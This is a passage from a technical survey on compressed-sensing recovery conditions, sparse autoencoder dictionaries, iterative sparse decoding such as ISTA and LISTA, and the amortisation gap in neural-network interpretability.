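The dictionaries of toy models are known exactly, and many are close to tight frames. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that some matrices learned by the toy models of Elhage and colleagues resemble equiangular tight frames, which have the lowest possible coherence. When features differ in frequency, as in the networks of Liu, Liu and Gore, the columns for the more frequent features resemble such a frame.

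A tight frame can also have the highest possible coherence. The opposite pairs that toy networks often learn form a tight frame, but μ and δ₂ are both 1, so RIP fails for every k. These networks therefore fail the standard conditions even though a ReLU decoder works on most of their inputs.

Borobia and colleagues propose a measure of how close a dictionary comes to the smallest possible interference. They take the average squared interference under the best linear readout and divide it by the minimum for any dictionary of the same shape. The ratio equals

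d/(m(m − d)) × (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/hₘ − m)

where hᵢ is the leverage score of feature i. The leverage scores add up to d, so the ratio is 1 exactly when they are all equal. Random dictionaries scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, which means that a ratio near 1 is no evidence that training found an efficient arrangement. It doesn't rule out duplicates either, since repeating every column of a tight frame with equal-length columns also gives a ratio of 1.

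They trained 400 small networks themselves, and the result depended strongly on the loss. Networks trained on squared error had ratios between 18.6 and 32.3. Ratios this high require some features to have very little leverage, as happens when training almost drops them. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more, the ratio was 1.0002. With this loss, the worst-case limit on k for recovery by a linear readout with a threshold rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks got wider, up to 400 dimensions. With squared error, the limit was 1. However, the large networks of Cowsik and colleagues performed as well as tight frames when trained on squared error, so that loss doesn't always have this effect.

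### Word vectors as a measurement matrix

Word vectors also form a dictionary with known columns. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) tested recovery with them on real text in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*. Each entry of x counts how often one word occurs in a document, and the matching column of A is that word's vector. Adding up the vectors of all the words in the document gives y = Ax exactly, so the experiment has no noise and doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis.

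The researchers trained the word vectors on Amazon product reviews, using from 50 to 1,600 dimensions. They took 200 documents from each of two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB, and tried to recover the words in each document with basis pursuit. IMDB documents are on average more than ten times as long as those in SST. The researchers measured recovery with the F1 score, which combines the share of a document's words that basis pursuit finds with the share of its answers that are correct. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors whose entries had equal size and random signs.

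The trained vectors reached near-perfect recovery with half as many dimensions as random vectors. This was unexpected because word vectors satisfy neither RIP nor low coherence. Training gives words with similar uses similar vectors, so synonyms have large inner products. Typical-case theorems for random supports don't explain the result either, because words that appear in the same document also tend to have similar vectors.

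The trained vectors' advantage depended on the inputs. At 200 dimensions, Arora and colleagues also tested sets of randomly chosen words instead of real documents, and the trained vectors did worse than the random ones. A recovery test with random supports would therefore have ranked the random matrix above the trained one, which is the wrong order for real text.

The condition on h suggests a partial explanation. If the words in a document have vectors close together and most other words lie farther away, it is easier to find a flat surface that separates the two groups. In a sample of 500 documents, this condition held more often for trained vectors than for random ones. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Khodak found that some words in a document have a small or even negative inner product with the sum of the document's vectors, and basis pursuit still recovers them. A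 one-pass readout that uses each word's own vector as its probe would miss these words.

The choice of decoder mattered even among iterative methods. Orthogonal matching pursuit often did poorly, probably because it is more sensitive to overlapping columns. A nonnegative version of it did almost as well as basis pursuit with one type of word vector but much worse with GloVe, a widely used type with a similar training objective.

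### Three questions about an estimated dictionary

For other layers, the columns usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which only estimates the network's dictionary. We have to ask separately whether the true dictionary meets a recovery condition, whether the estimate does, and whether recovery works on the inputs the network receives. If an autoencoder splits one feature into two nearly identical columns, the estimate has a coherence near 1 even when the true directions are perpendicular. An autoencoder can also merge two similar features into one column, which makes the estimate look better than the true dictionary.

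*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes in its theory that the true dictionary has μ below 1 and that k is below c/μ for some constant c. The true columns are not observable, so the researchers checked the autoencoder's estimate of them instead and found that it met both conditions. They justify this substitution by the autoencoder's low reconstruction error, but different sets of columns can reconstruct the same activations. The conditions are also weak unless c is specified. The coherence theorem corresponds to c of about 1/2, which would require μ below about 0.026 with 20 active features.

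Autoencoders usually operate where no dictionary could satisfy that theorem. For example, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on Pythia-70M, whose layers have 512 dimensions, with 64 features active at once in the main setting. The Welch bound puts μ at 0.041 or more for this shape, so coherence can guarantee recovery of at most 12 active features. RIP could not guarantee recovery with a random dictionary either, because a typical group of 128 Gaussian columns has a distortion of about 1.25, well above the limit of 0.707. But on typical nonnegative inputs without noise, the exact curve for basis pursuit allows about 135 active features. At this size, failing the uniform conditions is therefore almost no evidence about whether recovery works in practice.

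### Near-duplicate columns

Autoencoder training does little to prevent near-duplicate columns in the decoder matrix. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains why near-duplicates are more likely to persist there than in the encoder. Two features with almost the same encoder weights are active on the same inputs with the same values, so the autoencoder can replace them with a single feature whose decoder column is the sum of the two. This gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features. If two features have similar decoder columns but respond to different inputs, merging them brings no such benefit, and the usual training objective doesn't penalise the similarity.

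Even one pair of nearly identical columns rules out useful coherence and RIP guarantees. But without noise, basis pursuit can still distinguish two columns whose inner product is 0.99. If only the first is active, h = a₁ passes Khodak's test against the second, because h·a₁ is 1 and h·a₂ is 0.99.

With noise, a decoder can confuse the two columns. They are only 0.14 apart, so for a feature with the value 1, an error of 0.07 toward the wrong column is enough. In Mendoza-Smith's standard autoencoder, the reconstruction error was about 34 percent as long as the activation vector. Suppose the 64 active features all have the value 1 and nearly perpendicular directions, and the error is spread evenly over the 512 dimensions. The error's typical size in any one direction is then about 0.12, and a decoder choosing between the two columns would be wrong about 28 percent of the time. This would barely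 affect the reconstruction, because either column fits the activation vector about equally well. The mistake would matter only if the two columns had different meanings.

Near-duplicates are less of a problem if they are never active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which trains dictionaries with matching pursuit, points out that such a dictionary can then contain closely aligned directions. Once the decoder selects one and subtracts its contribution, the remainder of y has almost no component along the other.

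### Overlaps in released dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues computed their interference ratio for 40 released matrices with 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 features per dimension. Their abstract describes 24 as autoencoder decoders and 16 as output matrices of ordinary network layers, but their introduction calls all 40 autoencoders.

Every matrix had more interference on average than a random one of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. In the worst case, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than in the random matrix before no linear readout with a threshold could recover some feature. The average excess is small, at most about 20 percent, but a matrix with a small average excess can still contain near-duplicates, so the coherence of the released dictionaries can't be inferred from these ratios.

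To find the source of the excess, the researchers trained autoencoders in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of the language model. In all ten pairs of layers, the autoencoder for the random copy had a ratio of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, so the excess comes mostly from what the language model learned and not from the fitting procedure. This is indirect evidence about the true dictionary. The model's feature directions may be unevenly spread, but its activations could also vary mainly along a few directions, which would pull the autoencoder's columns toward those directions.

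### Training penalties that reduce overlap

Researchers can also push the columns apart during training. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, penalized the squared inner products between the decoder columns of an autoencoder in the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder had 65,536 features, 20 of them active at once. They fine-tuned it without the penalty and at three penalty strengths, then in each case fixed its decoder and fine-tuned the language model around it. Stronger penalties led to less overlap between columns, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly.

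The aim was to change one feature without disturbing the others. If feature j changes by an amount t, the readout of feature i changes by t(aᵢ·aⱼ), so smaller inner products limit the side effects. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem.

To save computation, each training step applied the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen columns, so any given pair of near-duplicates contributed to the penalty only about once in 4,100 steps. The study reports mean squared overlap, which doesn't show whether such pairs remained. The language model also adapted to the new decoder, so low overlap in the result doesn't imply low overlap in the original model's dictionary.

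*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises a different quantity, the inner product between one feature's encoder weights and another feature's decoder column (bᵢ·aⱼ in the notation used here). The penalty is meant to discourage several features for the same concept, such as "dog". Making bᵢ·aⱼ small reduces interference in a one-pass readout, but it doesn't necessarily reduce aᵢ·aⱼ, since probes can avoid interference even when the feature directions overlap strongly.

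### A dictionary designed for recovery

Mendoza-Smith builds a structure from compressed sensing into the dictionary before training. Each feature's column can be nonzero in only w positions, which are chosen at random and then fixed. Training sets only the values in those positions. The pattern should form an expander, which means that any small set of features uses almost as many different positions as possible. If s features use N different positions, the fractional shortfall from the maximum of sw is 1 − N/(sw). It is zero when no two features share a position.

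Let ε be the largest shortfall for any set of up to 2k features, and let β be √w times the largest absolute entry of any unit-length column. β is 1 if all the nonzero entries in every column have the same size, and larger otherwise. Mendoza-Smith proved that every k-sparse x has its own y if

2β²ε < 1

To see why, consider a 2k-sparse vector v. If its features used separate positions, their contributions to Av couldn't cancel. The expander property limits how many positions they share, and β limits how large the entries in those positions can be. When the number of shared positions and the size of their entries are both small enough, cancellation can't reduce Av to zero.

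The trained autoencoders don't meet this condition. Mendoza-Smith used random draws and a greedy algorithm to search for sets of features that violate it, and found 2β²ε well above 1 in every configuration tested. A short calculation for k = 64 shows why. Even when β = 1, the condition requires a shortfall below 0.5 for every set of features. With w = 7, a typical random set of 128 features has a shortfall of about 0.53. With w = 50, the 128 features have 6,400 nonzero entries in 512 positions, so the shortfall is at least 0.92. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design and does not claim that it covers these experiments.

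On real activations, the 64 active features had a median shortfall of 0.36 at w = 7. A random set of that size would have a shortfall of about 0.33, so features that are active together share slightly more positions than they would by chance.

The autoencoders still preserve much of the information that the language model uses. The table shows the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the same loss as setting the activations to zero. Each reconstruction uses 64 active features.

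| Language model | Dense dictionary | Expander dictionary, w = 7 | Reduction in learned decoder values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.947 | 0.817 | 73-fold |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 0.983 | 0.828 | 293-fold |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 12 | 0.958 | 0.608 | 293-fold |

The variety of positions also matters. For comparison, Mendoza-Smith divided the positions into separate blocks and assigned each column to one block, so that many columns used exactly the same positions. On Pythia-70M with w = 200, the share of features that were never active rose from 0.7 to 6.2 percent. (The paper calls this roughly a hundredfold increase, but these figures give about ninefold.)

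None of this shows that the language models themselves use sparse columns. At w = 7, more than 80 percent of the expander features had no close match among the features of a dense autoencoder, judged by which inputs activated them. Even two dense autoencoders trained from different random starting points differed in 68 percent of their features. A designer can therefore choose a dictionary partly for its recovery properties and still reconstruct the activations moderately well, but the network's own dictionary need not have those properties.

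## Can a neural network carry out the iterative search that recovery theory assumes?

A dictionary with good recovery properties is useful only if something decodes the activations. A network's weights are fixed, but some sparse recovery algorithms consist of steps that look much like network layers.

### Iterative soft thresholding

The simplest of these algorithms is iterative soft thresholding (ISTA). It solves the lasso by minimising

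½‖y − Ax‖² + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₘ|)

The estimate x starts at zero, and each pass has four steps:

1. Compute the residual y − Ax, the part of y that the current estimate doesn't explain.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every feature direction.
3. Divide these numbers by L, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, and add them to the estimate. Dividing by L prevents overshooting.
4. Move every entry toward zero by λ/L, and set entries smaller than that to zero.

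In one line,

new x = threshold(x + Aᵀ(y − Ax)/L)

Approximate message passing repeats the same steps but adds a multiple of the old residual.

### An example in three passes

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and four features. The directions of features 3 and 4 lie in the same plane as a₁, the direction of feature 1, at 60 degrees on either side of it, so each has an inner product of 1/2 with a₁. The direction of feature 2 is perpendicular to that plane. Feature 1 is strongly active (3), feature 2 is weakly active (1.2), and the other two are inactive. For this dictionary L = 1.5, and we choose λ = 0.9, so the threshold λ/L is 0.6.

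The inner products of y with the four directions are 3, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5. Both inactive features score higher than feature 2, so no single threshold on these numbers finds the right support. ISTA finds it in three passes:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After pass 2 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
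| After pass 3 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The first pass gives the two wrong features twice the value of feature 2. Since a₃ + a₄ = a₁, the estimate reconstructs 1.8a₁ + 0.2a₂ and leaves a residual of 1.2a₁ + a₂. The residual's inner product with each wrong feature is 0.6, down from 1.5. The second pass therefore adds 0.4 to each of them, and thresholding subtracts 0.6. The third pass does the same, which brings both to zero.

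The final values of the active features are too low by λ, but solving y = Ax on the correct support gives the exact values. A smaller λ also reduces the error but slows the search. With λ = 0.09, the values are only 0.09 too low, but the wrong features take 48 passes to disappear instead of three. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a general trade-off. Until the support stops changing, ISTA's error typically shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of passes, unless λ is large.

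### One layer is the first pass

Rearranging the formula separates the input from the current estimate:

new x = threshold(Aᵀy/L + (I − AᵀA/L)x)

In the first pass x is zero, so the second term vanishes. If features can't be negative, this pass computes ReLU(Aᵀy/L − λ/L), which is an ordinary layer with weights Aᵀ/L and a negative bias.

A single layer therefore lacks the second term. For two different features i and j, the matrix in that term has the entry −(aᵢ·aⱼ)/L, so each active feature lowers the estimates of features with similar directions, subtracting what it already explains. In the example, feature 1 eliminates features 3 and 4 this way.

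### The argument from depth

The case against iteration in a network starts from how layers work. Each layer applies its weights once, and the next layer has to use the result immediately. Elhage and colleagues relied on this when they argued for linear representations. A network could spread the passes over several layers, but those layers would then be less available for other computation. ISTA can need hundreds or thousands of passes, according to Xin, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?*

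The more dimensions a layer has beyond the minimum for recovery, the fewer passes it needs. In the running example, the state-evolution formula of Donoho and colleagues implies that each pass of approximate message passing multiplies the squared error by at most about 1,310/d, where d is the number of dimensions and 1,310 is the boundary for basis pursuit. With 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 0.32, so nine passes are enough to reduce the squared error by a factor of 10,000. With 1,400 dimensions, the same reduction can take about 139 passes. A network with more dimensions can therefore use fewer layers, and one well above the boundary wouldn't need hundreds.

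Width is a more serious obstacle. The estimate x has one entry per feature, so each pass needs a million units to process 4,096 activations. The matrix I − AᵀA/L has 10¹² entries. Multiplying by A and then by Aᵀ avoids storing it, but each still has about four billion entries. A layer that uses superposition because it has too few units to represent each feature separately would need one unit per feature to run the algorithm in this form.

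### Learning the steps

In 2010, Gregor and LeCun turned a fixed number of ISTA passes into the layers of a network and trained its weights. Each layer of their learned ISTA (LISTA) computes

new x = threshold(W₁y + W₂x)

with its own threshold. The training data are pairs of a sparse x and the corresponding y = Ax, all with the same dictionary. Chen and colleagues report that such networks, usually with 10 to 20 layers, match ISTA's accuracy with one or two orders of magnitude fewer passes.

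For several years nobody had proved how fast LISTA converges. Chen and colleagues first showed that W₂ must approach I − W₁A and the thresholds must approach zero if the network's output is to approach the true x for every k-sparse input as layers are added. This result assumes bounded feature values, bounded weights and no noise. Training can set W₁, but the network still has to subtract the part of the measurements that the current estimate accounts for.

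They then proved that suitable weights make the error shrink geometrically. Let the rows of W₁ be probes bᵢ with bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, chosen to make the largest interference |bᵢ·aⱼ| as small as possible, and call that minimum μ̃. Let E be the largest possible sum of absolute errors over all permitted inputs after some layer. The next layer's threshold is μ̃E, which is high enough to keep every inactive feature at zero. Each active feature then has two sources of error: interference from the other k − 1 active features and the threshold itself. Added up over the active features, these give

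new E ≤ μ̃(k − 1)E + kμ̃E = μ̃(2k − 1)E

The error therefore shrinks by a constant factor per layer if k < (1 + 1/μ̃)/2. With bounded noise, it shrinks to a level proportional to the noise.

This condition has the same form as the coherence condition for basis pursuit and is just as restrictive. The Welch bound also applies to μ̃, so with 4,096 dimensions and a million features the theorem covers at most 32 active features. Even in the best case, the required depth rises steeply near that limit. Reducing the bound on the error by a factor of 100 takes four layers at k = 10 and 259 at k = 32. If the dictionary is an equiangular tight frame and the active features have equal values, a one-pass ReLU readout can already identify which features are active under the same condition. The extra layers make the estimated values accurate and can reveal features too weak for the first pass to detect.

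LISTA can work with many more active features than the condition allows. Chen and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on a Gaussian dictionary with 250 dimensions and 500 features, each active with probability 0.1. The inputs had 50 active features on average, while their theorem can't cover more than 11 for any dictionary of that size. Without noise, the error fell roughly exponentially with depth, much faster than for ISTA over the same 16 passes. This is consistent with the typical-case theory, since the Donoho–Tanner curve puts the limit for typical inputs at about 96 active features here.

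### Dictionaries with similar columns

Feature directions in a trained network may overlap much more than random ones. Xin and colleagues studied whether learned layers can handle this overlap. They began with iterative hard thresholding, which keeps the k largest entries of the estimate in each pass and sets the rest to zero. If the matrix's restricted isometry constant δ₃ₖ is below 1/√32, or about 0.18, the algorithm's error at least halves in every pass. A matrix with similar columns easily violates this condition.

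If the columns are similar because they all share a few directions, learned weights can remove that similarity. Xin and colleagues proved that a network with the same weights in every layer can cancel r such directions, though this uses up roughly r measurements.

This fails when the columns form many tight clusters around different directions, because removing those directions would leave too few dimensions. Layers with different weights can still succeed. Xin and colleagues constructed a sequence in which the early layers find the active clusters and the later ones find the active features within them. Their proof requires the cluster directions, together with the differences within clusters, to satisfy a restricted isometry condition. The layers also need gates that store which clusters are active.

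In their main experiment, the dictionary had 20 dimensions and 100 strongly correlated features, with up to 10 active at once. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on 600,000 examples to predict only which features were active. It found the correct set more often than ISTA, iterative hard thresholding and two earlier learned networks. It took about a microsecond per input, compared with 0.74 seconds for ISTA.

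The network didn't match the algorithm exactly. Its accuracy fell when the researchers removed its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Accuracy also fell when they trained the network to minimize squared error instead of to identify the support, the set of nonzero entries. Language models aren't trained directly for either goal, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a decoder.

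*Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a standard convolutional network can also reproduce K steps of a LISTA variant exactly, with depth proportional to K log(d + m). The number of weights grows as K(m + d)², which is about 10¹³ for ten steps in the running example, ignoring the constant factor. The theorem therefore resolves the objection about fixed weights but not the one about width.

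### Recurrent circuits

A circuit with feedback connections can iterate without using up layers. In the locally competitive algorithm, which Rozell and colleagues proposed as a model of sparse coding in the brain, each feature has one neuron with an internal potential uᵢ. Apart from a time constant, the potentials change according to

rate of change of u = Aᵀy − u − (AᵀA − I)x, where x = threshold(u)

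The first term drives each neuron according to how well its feature direction matches the input. The second makes the neuron's potential decay. The third lets active neurons inhibit neurons with similar directions, while neurons whose potential is below the threshold λ send no signal. When the circuit settles, every active feature has an inner product of λ or −λ with the residual y − Ax. ISTA stops under the same condition, so both solve the lasso.

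Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, proved that the circuit converges to the solution from any starting point if the solution is unique. Under mild conditions it reaches the solution's support in finite time, and under stronger conditions the error decreases exponentially. *Convergence of LCA Flows to (C)LASSO Solutions* (2016) extends the convergence results and covers features that can't be negative. *Sparse Coding by Spiking Neural Networks* (2017) studies a version whose neurons communicate by spikes, and *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) runs the algorithm on a brain-inspired chip.

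Simple neurons can therefore carry out the search physically. But the circuit has one neuron per feature and takes time to settle. *WARP-LCA* (2024) reports that the standard algorithm needs hundreds of iterations on image data. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no feedback connections within a layer, so it would have to carry out the iterations in successive layers.

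### Transformers as sparse solvers

*On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that a transformer can carry out the iterative search that recovery theory assumes, for a problem given in its prompt. The prompt contains the rows of a measurement matrix, each with its measured value, and a new row whose value the model has to predict. A sparse vector of coefficients, which the model never sees, determines all the values.

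In this construction, each transformer layer performs one LISTA-type step. The attention part, which combines information from different positions in the prompt, computes the residual and correlates it with the measurement rows. The feedforward part then uses ReLUs to apply soft thresholding. Because attention takes the measurement matrix from the prompt, the same weights work for different matrices, whereas ordinary LISTA needs retraining for each one.

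The theorem assumes random measurement rows, bounded values and no noise. It then guarantees, with high probability, that the error shrinks geometrically with the number of layers. In the notation used here, with m coefficients of which k are nonzero, the number of measurements must be at least

8(4k − 2)² ln(mk/q)/c

where q is the permitted failure probability and c is an unspecified constant. The requirement grows with the square of k, like the uniform bound for a one-pass linear readout.

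The experiments used much smaller problems, with 20 coefficients, three of them nonzero, and 10 measurements. For k = 3 the theorem requires 800/c measurements times a logarithm, so it is unlikely to cover this case. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model, and a smaller 12-layer transformer with the same attention and ReLU structure as their construction. When every test problem had a new random matrix, both had lower prediction errors than ISTA run for 12 passes, and GPT-2 had the lowest. Ordinary LISTA did worst on new matrices, but it did about as well as the smaller transformer when the matrix stayed the same as in training.

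These results show what transformers can learn when trained only on sparse recovery problems. The comparison measures prediction error, so it doesn't establish that the trained models use the constructed algorithm. Both transformers also improved greatly when the nonzero coefficients always fell among the first ten positions, so the models learned to exploit regularities in the training problems.

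The task also differs from superposition because the measurements are examples in the prompt rather than the model's own activation vector, and the sparse vector is the unknown rule connecting those examples rather than the model's own features. The smaller transformer had 42 dimensions per position, enough to hold a complete measurement row, a complete estimate of the 20 coefficients, and two extra numbers, so it never had to compress the estimate.

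### What trained networks do

Vompa takes the result by Liu and colleagues as evidence that language models can decode iteratively. In this view, each layer adds information to the residual stream, the running sum that passes through a transformer, and later layers refine the estimates of features already there. But Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative and says that how much they use such decoding is unknown.

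Researchers have directly observed a simpler kind of interference control in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of its input features with fewer neurons than features. One neuron stored two features with input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. When the first feature was 1, the neuron's activation was 2, which contributed the correct value of 1 to the first output but also added 4 of interference to the second. Another neuron then inhibited the second output strongly enough to make its total negative, and the final ReLU set it to zero. The network had learned to subtract interference that depends on which feature is active, but it did so within one hidden layer.

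Another toy network uses no iteration. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a network with one hidden layer to apply a ReLU to each of its inputs, which outnumber the hidden neurons. The training loss raises errors to the fourth power. In the trained network, each feature activates a small set of neurons, and the output layer decodes the result with the pseudoinverse of the input weights.

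The pseudoinverse is a fixed matrix that accounts for the overlaps between all features at once. ISTA converges to it when λ is zero, because without a threshold all the passes combine into a single linear map. In the example with four features, applying the pseudoinverse to y gives (2, 1.2, 1, 1), so the two inactive features still receive substantial values. Only the thresholds between passes make the subtraction depend on which features are active.

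Showing that a language model decodes iteratively would take more evidence than good predictions. Suppose later layers subtract the interference from features that earlier layers have already estimated. Removing an early layer's estimate of a strong feature, while leaving the feature's contribution to the activation vector in place, should then raise the later estimates of inactive features with similar directions. Researchers would also have to rule out an ordinary learned association between those features as the cause of the increase.

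### Recovery or computation?

A network may not need to solve the recovery problem, because its task is to produce an output. A neuron that depends on one feature doesn't need accurate readouts of the other 999,999. In the running example, Vompa's bound for a one-pass readout falls from about 15,300 dimensions to 4,200 if the readout only has to be right about one given feature on 99 percent of inputs. However, a feature active on one input in 10,000 could then have up to 100 false alarms for every true activation. Limiting false alarms to one for every ten true activations raises the bound to about 9,800 dimensions.

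Computing an output can also be harder than recovering the input. Shi and colleagues point out that a code can preserve a set of true-or-false features even if which pairs are both true can't be read off from it. The next layer still has to compute which pairs are both true and keep interference out of its output.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, including permutations and pairwise logical operations, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. For a million outputs, that is about 3,700 neurons and 14 million parameters if the constants are 1. They also showed that a network can compute pairwise ANDs with nearly this few neurons and parameters.

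A network of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. With n = 4,096 and a constant of 1, this is about two million. From 4,096 dimensions, basis pursuit could recover 100 active features out of about six trillion. A network may therefore be able to compute with far fewer features than a layer can store, even if it could decode its activations perfectly.

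## How much do sparse autoencoders lose by inferring features in one pass?

A network may be able to use its features without decoding them, but a researcher who wants to know which features are active in a layer has to decode them. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder does this in one pass. Training the encoder takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and encoding each later input takes very little. Statisticians call this amortisation. The amortisation gap is the difference in accuracy between such an encoder and a separate search for the best sparse code for each input.

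### Why the gap is never zero

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU always has an amortisation gap if the layer has more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once. The gap remains even when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, which lets a per-input search recover every feature exactly.

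The proof compares ranks. Each feature i has a probe bᵢ, and the inner products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m-by-m matrix. It is enough to consider inputs whose active features all have the value 1.

1. If only feature i is active, its readout must be 1, so bᵢ·aᵢ = 1.
2. If feature j is active as well, the readout of feature i becomes 1 + bᵢ·aⱼ. It must still be 1, so bᵢ·aⱼ = 0.
3. Repeating step 2 for every pair gives a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank m.
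4. The table is the product of an m-by-d matrix of probes and the d-by-m dictionary, so its rank is at most d. This is a contradiction, because m is greater than d.

A bias doesn't help, because it shifts the readouts in steps 1 and 2 by the same amount. Many recent autoencoders replace the ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest readouts and sets the rest to zero. The argument also applies to them, because TopK doesn't change the values it keeps.

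### Finding the active features is easier than finding their values

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that one pass can identify all the active features on nearly all inputs, and on every input if k is small enough. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem because it only requires a positive readout for active features, while O'Neill and colleagues require the readout to equal the feature's value.

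With the three directions at 120 degrees, a one-pass encoder can exactly recover every binary input with up to two active features. If the first two features have the value 1, the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. A step function that returns 1 above a threshold of 1/4 and 0 below it turns these into the correct (1, 1, 0), and it also works when one feature or none is active. But if the values can vary, the first inner product is 1/2 for both (1, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0), and no function of that number alone can return 1 in one case and 1/2 in the other.

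O'Neill and colleagues explain the apparent conflict between the theorem and earlier guarantees for ReLU autoencoders in a similar way. Those guarantees assume random inputs and weights that start near the true dictionary, and they allow approximate answers or a small chance of failure, whereas the theorem requires exact recovery of every k-sparse input.

Borobia and colleagues' version of the Welch bound gives a size for the gap, which the proof does not. If every probe reads its own feature at full strength, the squared interference between two features averages at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For 1,000 features (m) in 200 dimensions (d), this is 0.004. If 20 features are active and their values have random signs and a variance of 1, each active value is off by about 0.28. An encoder can therefore be slightly wrong on almost every input and still identify most active features.

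### Experiments with known features

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient, matching each learned feature to a true one and averaging the absolute correlations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale.

They compared the ordinary encoder with three alternatives. The first was an encoder with a hidden layer. The second kept the autoencoder's dictionary but optimised the code separately for each input. The third was sparse coding, which learns the dictionary and finds the codes by optimisation, without an encoder.

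| What the researchers supplied | Result |
|---|---|
| The true feature values, as training targets | The widest hidden-layer encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the ordinary one |
| The true dictionary | Hidden-layer encoders scored nearly 10 percent higher, and per-input optimisation scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10 percent higher than the other methods, which were about equal |

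In the last setting, optimising the codes with the autoencoder's own dictionary barely helped, although the same procedure had done best with the true dictionary.

This small problem is near the limit of recovery. For features of either sign, the boundary for basis pursuit on the Donoho–Tanner curve is about 7.9 dimensions, so even an exact solver would often fail with eight. The paper describes the active values as normally distributed. If the negative values were kept, a ReLU code could match only the positive ones, and even a perfect match of those would have a correlation of about 0.73 with the feature. Some of the advantage of sparse coding may therefore come from allowing negative values.

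A larger run with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features avoids the first problem, because the boundary is at about 104 dimensions. The researchers again supplied the true feature values for training, and the gap was slightly larger than in the smaller run. However, the encoders had no biases. By the estimate above, the 980 inactive features would together receive about twice as much squared activity as the 20 active ones contain, and a negative bias would remove much of this excess. O'Neill and colleagues found that biases made no significant difference to the ordinary encoder, but a bias matters more when inactive features greatly outnumber active ones.

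### Interpretability scores on GPT-2

The same study trained three models on 406 million tokens of text, using activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Each model learned 16,896 features for 768 dimensions. The first had an ordinary encoder, and the second had one with a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The third used the locally competitive algorithm, with 100 optimisation steps per batch.

The researchers then sampled 500 features from each model. GPT-4o explained each feature based on the inputs that activated it most strongly and its effect on the model's predictions. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two models.

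If a test has as many activating as non-activating examples, always answering "active" gives an F1 score of 0.67. A median of 0.6 is therefore poor, and the difference between the models is large. But this difference isn't evidence for iterative inference, because the only model that iterated did no better than the ordinary autoencoder. The iterative model also had the highest reconstruction error, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly. The scores show that a more complex encoder doesn't necessarily produce less interpretable features.

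### Comparing decoders as the number of dimensions grows

These experiments leave open whether autoencoders fall short because of their encoders or their dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They used Gaussian dictionaries and gave each active feature a random value between 0 and 1. Their per-input decoder was FISTA, a faster version of ISTA.

The first experiment varied d/m for 50, 100 and 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 of them active. Given the true dictionary, FISTA went sharply from poor to nearly perfect recovery. The autoencoders also improved, but their correlation with the true features levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5, even with far more dimensions than FISTA needed.

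FISTA's transition was near d = 2k ln(m/k). For 100 features with 10 active, this formula gives about 46 dimensions, while the Donoho–Tanner curve for features of either sign gives about 33. In problems this small, recovery normally becomes reliable only well above the curve.

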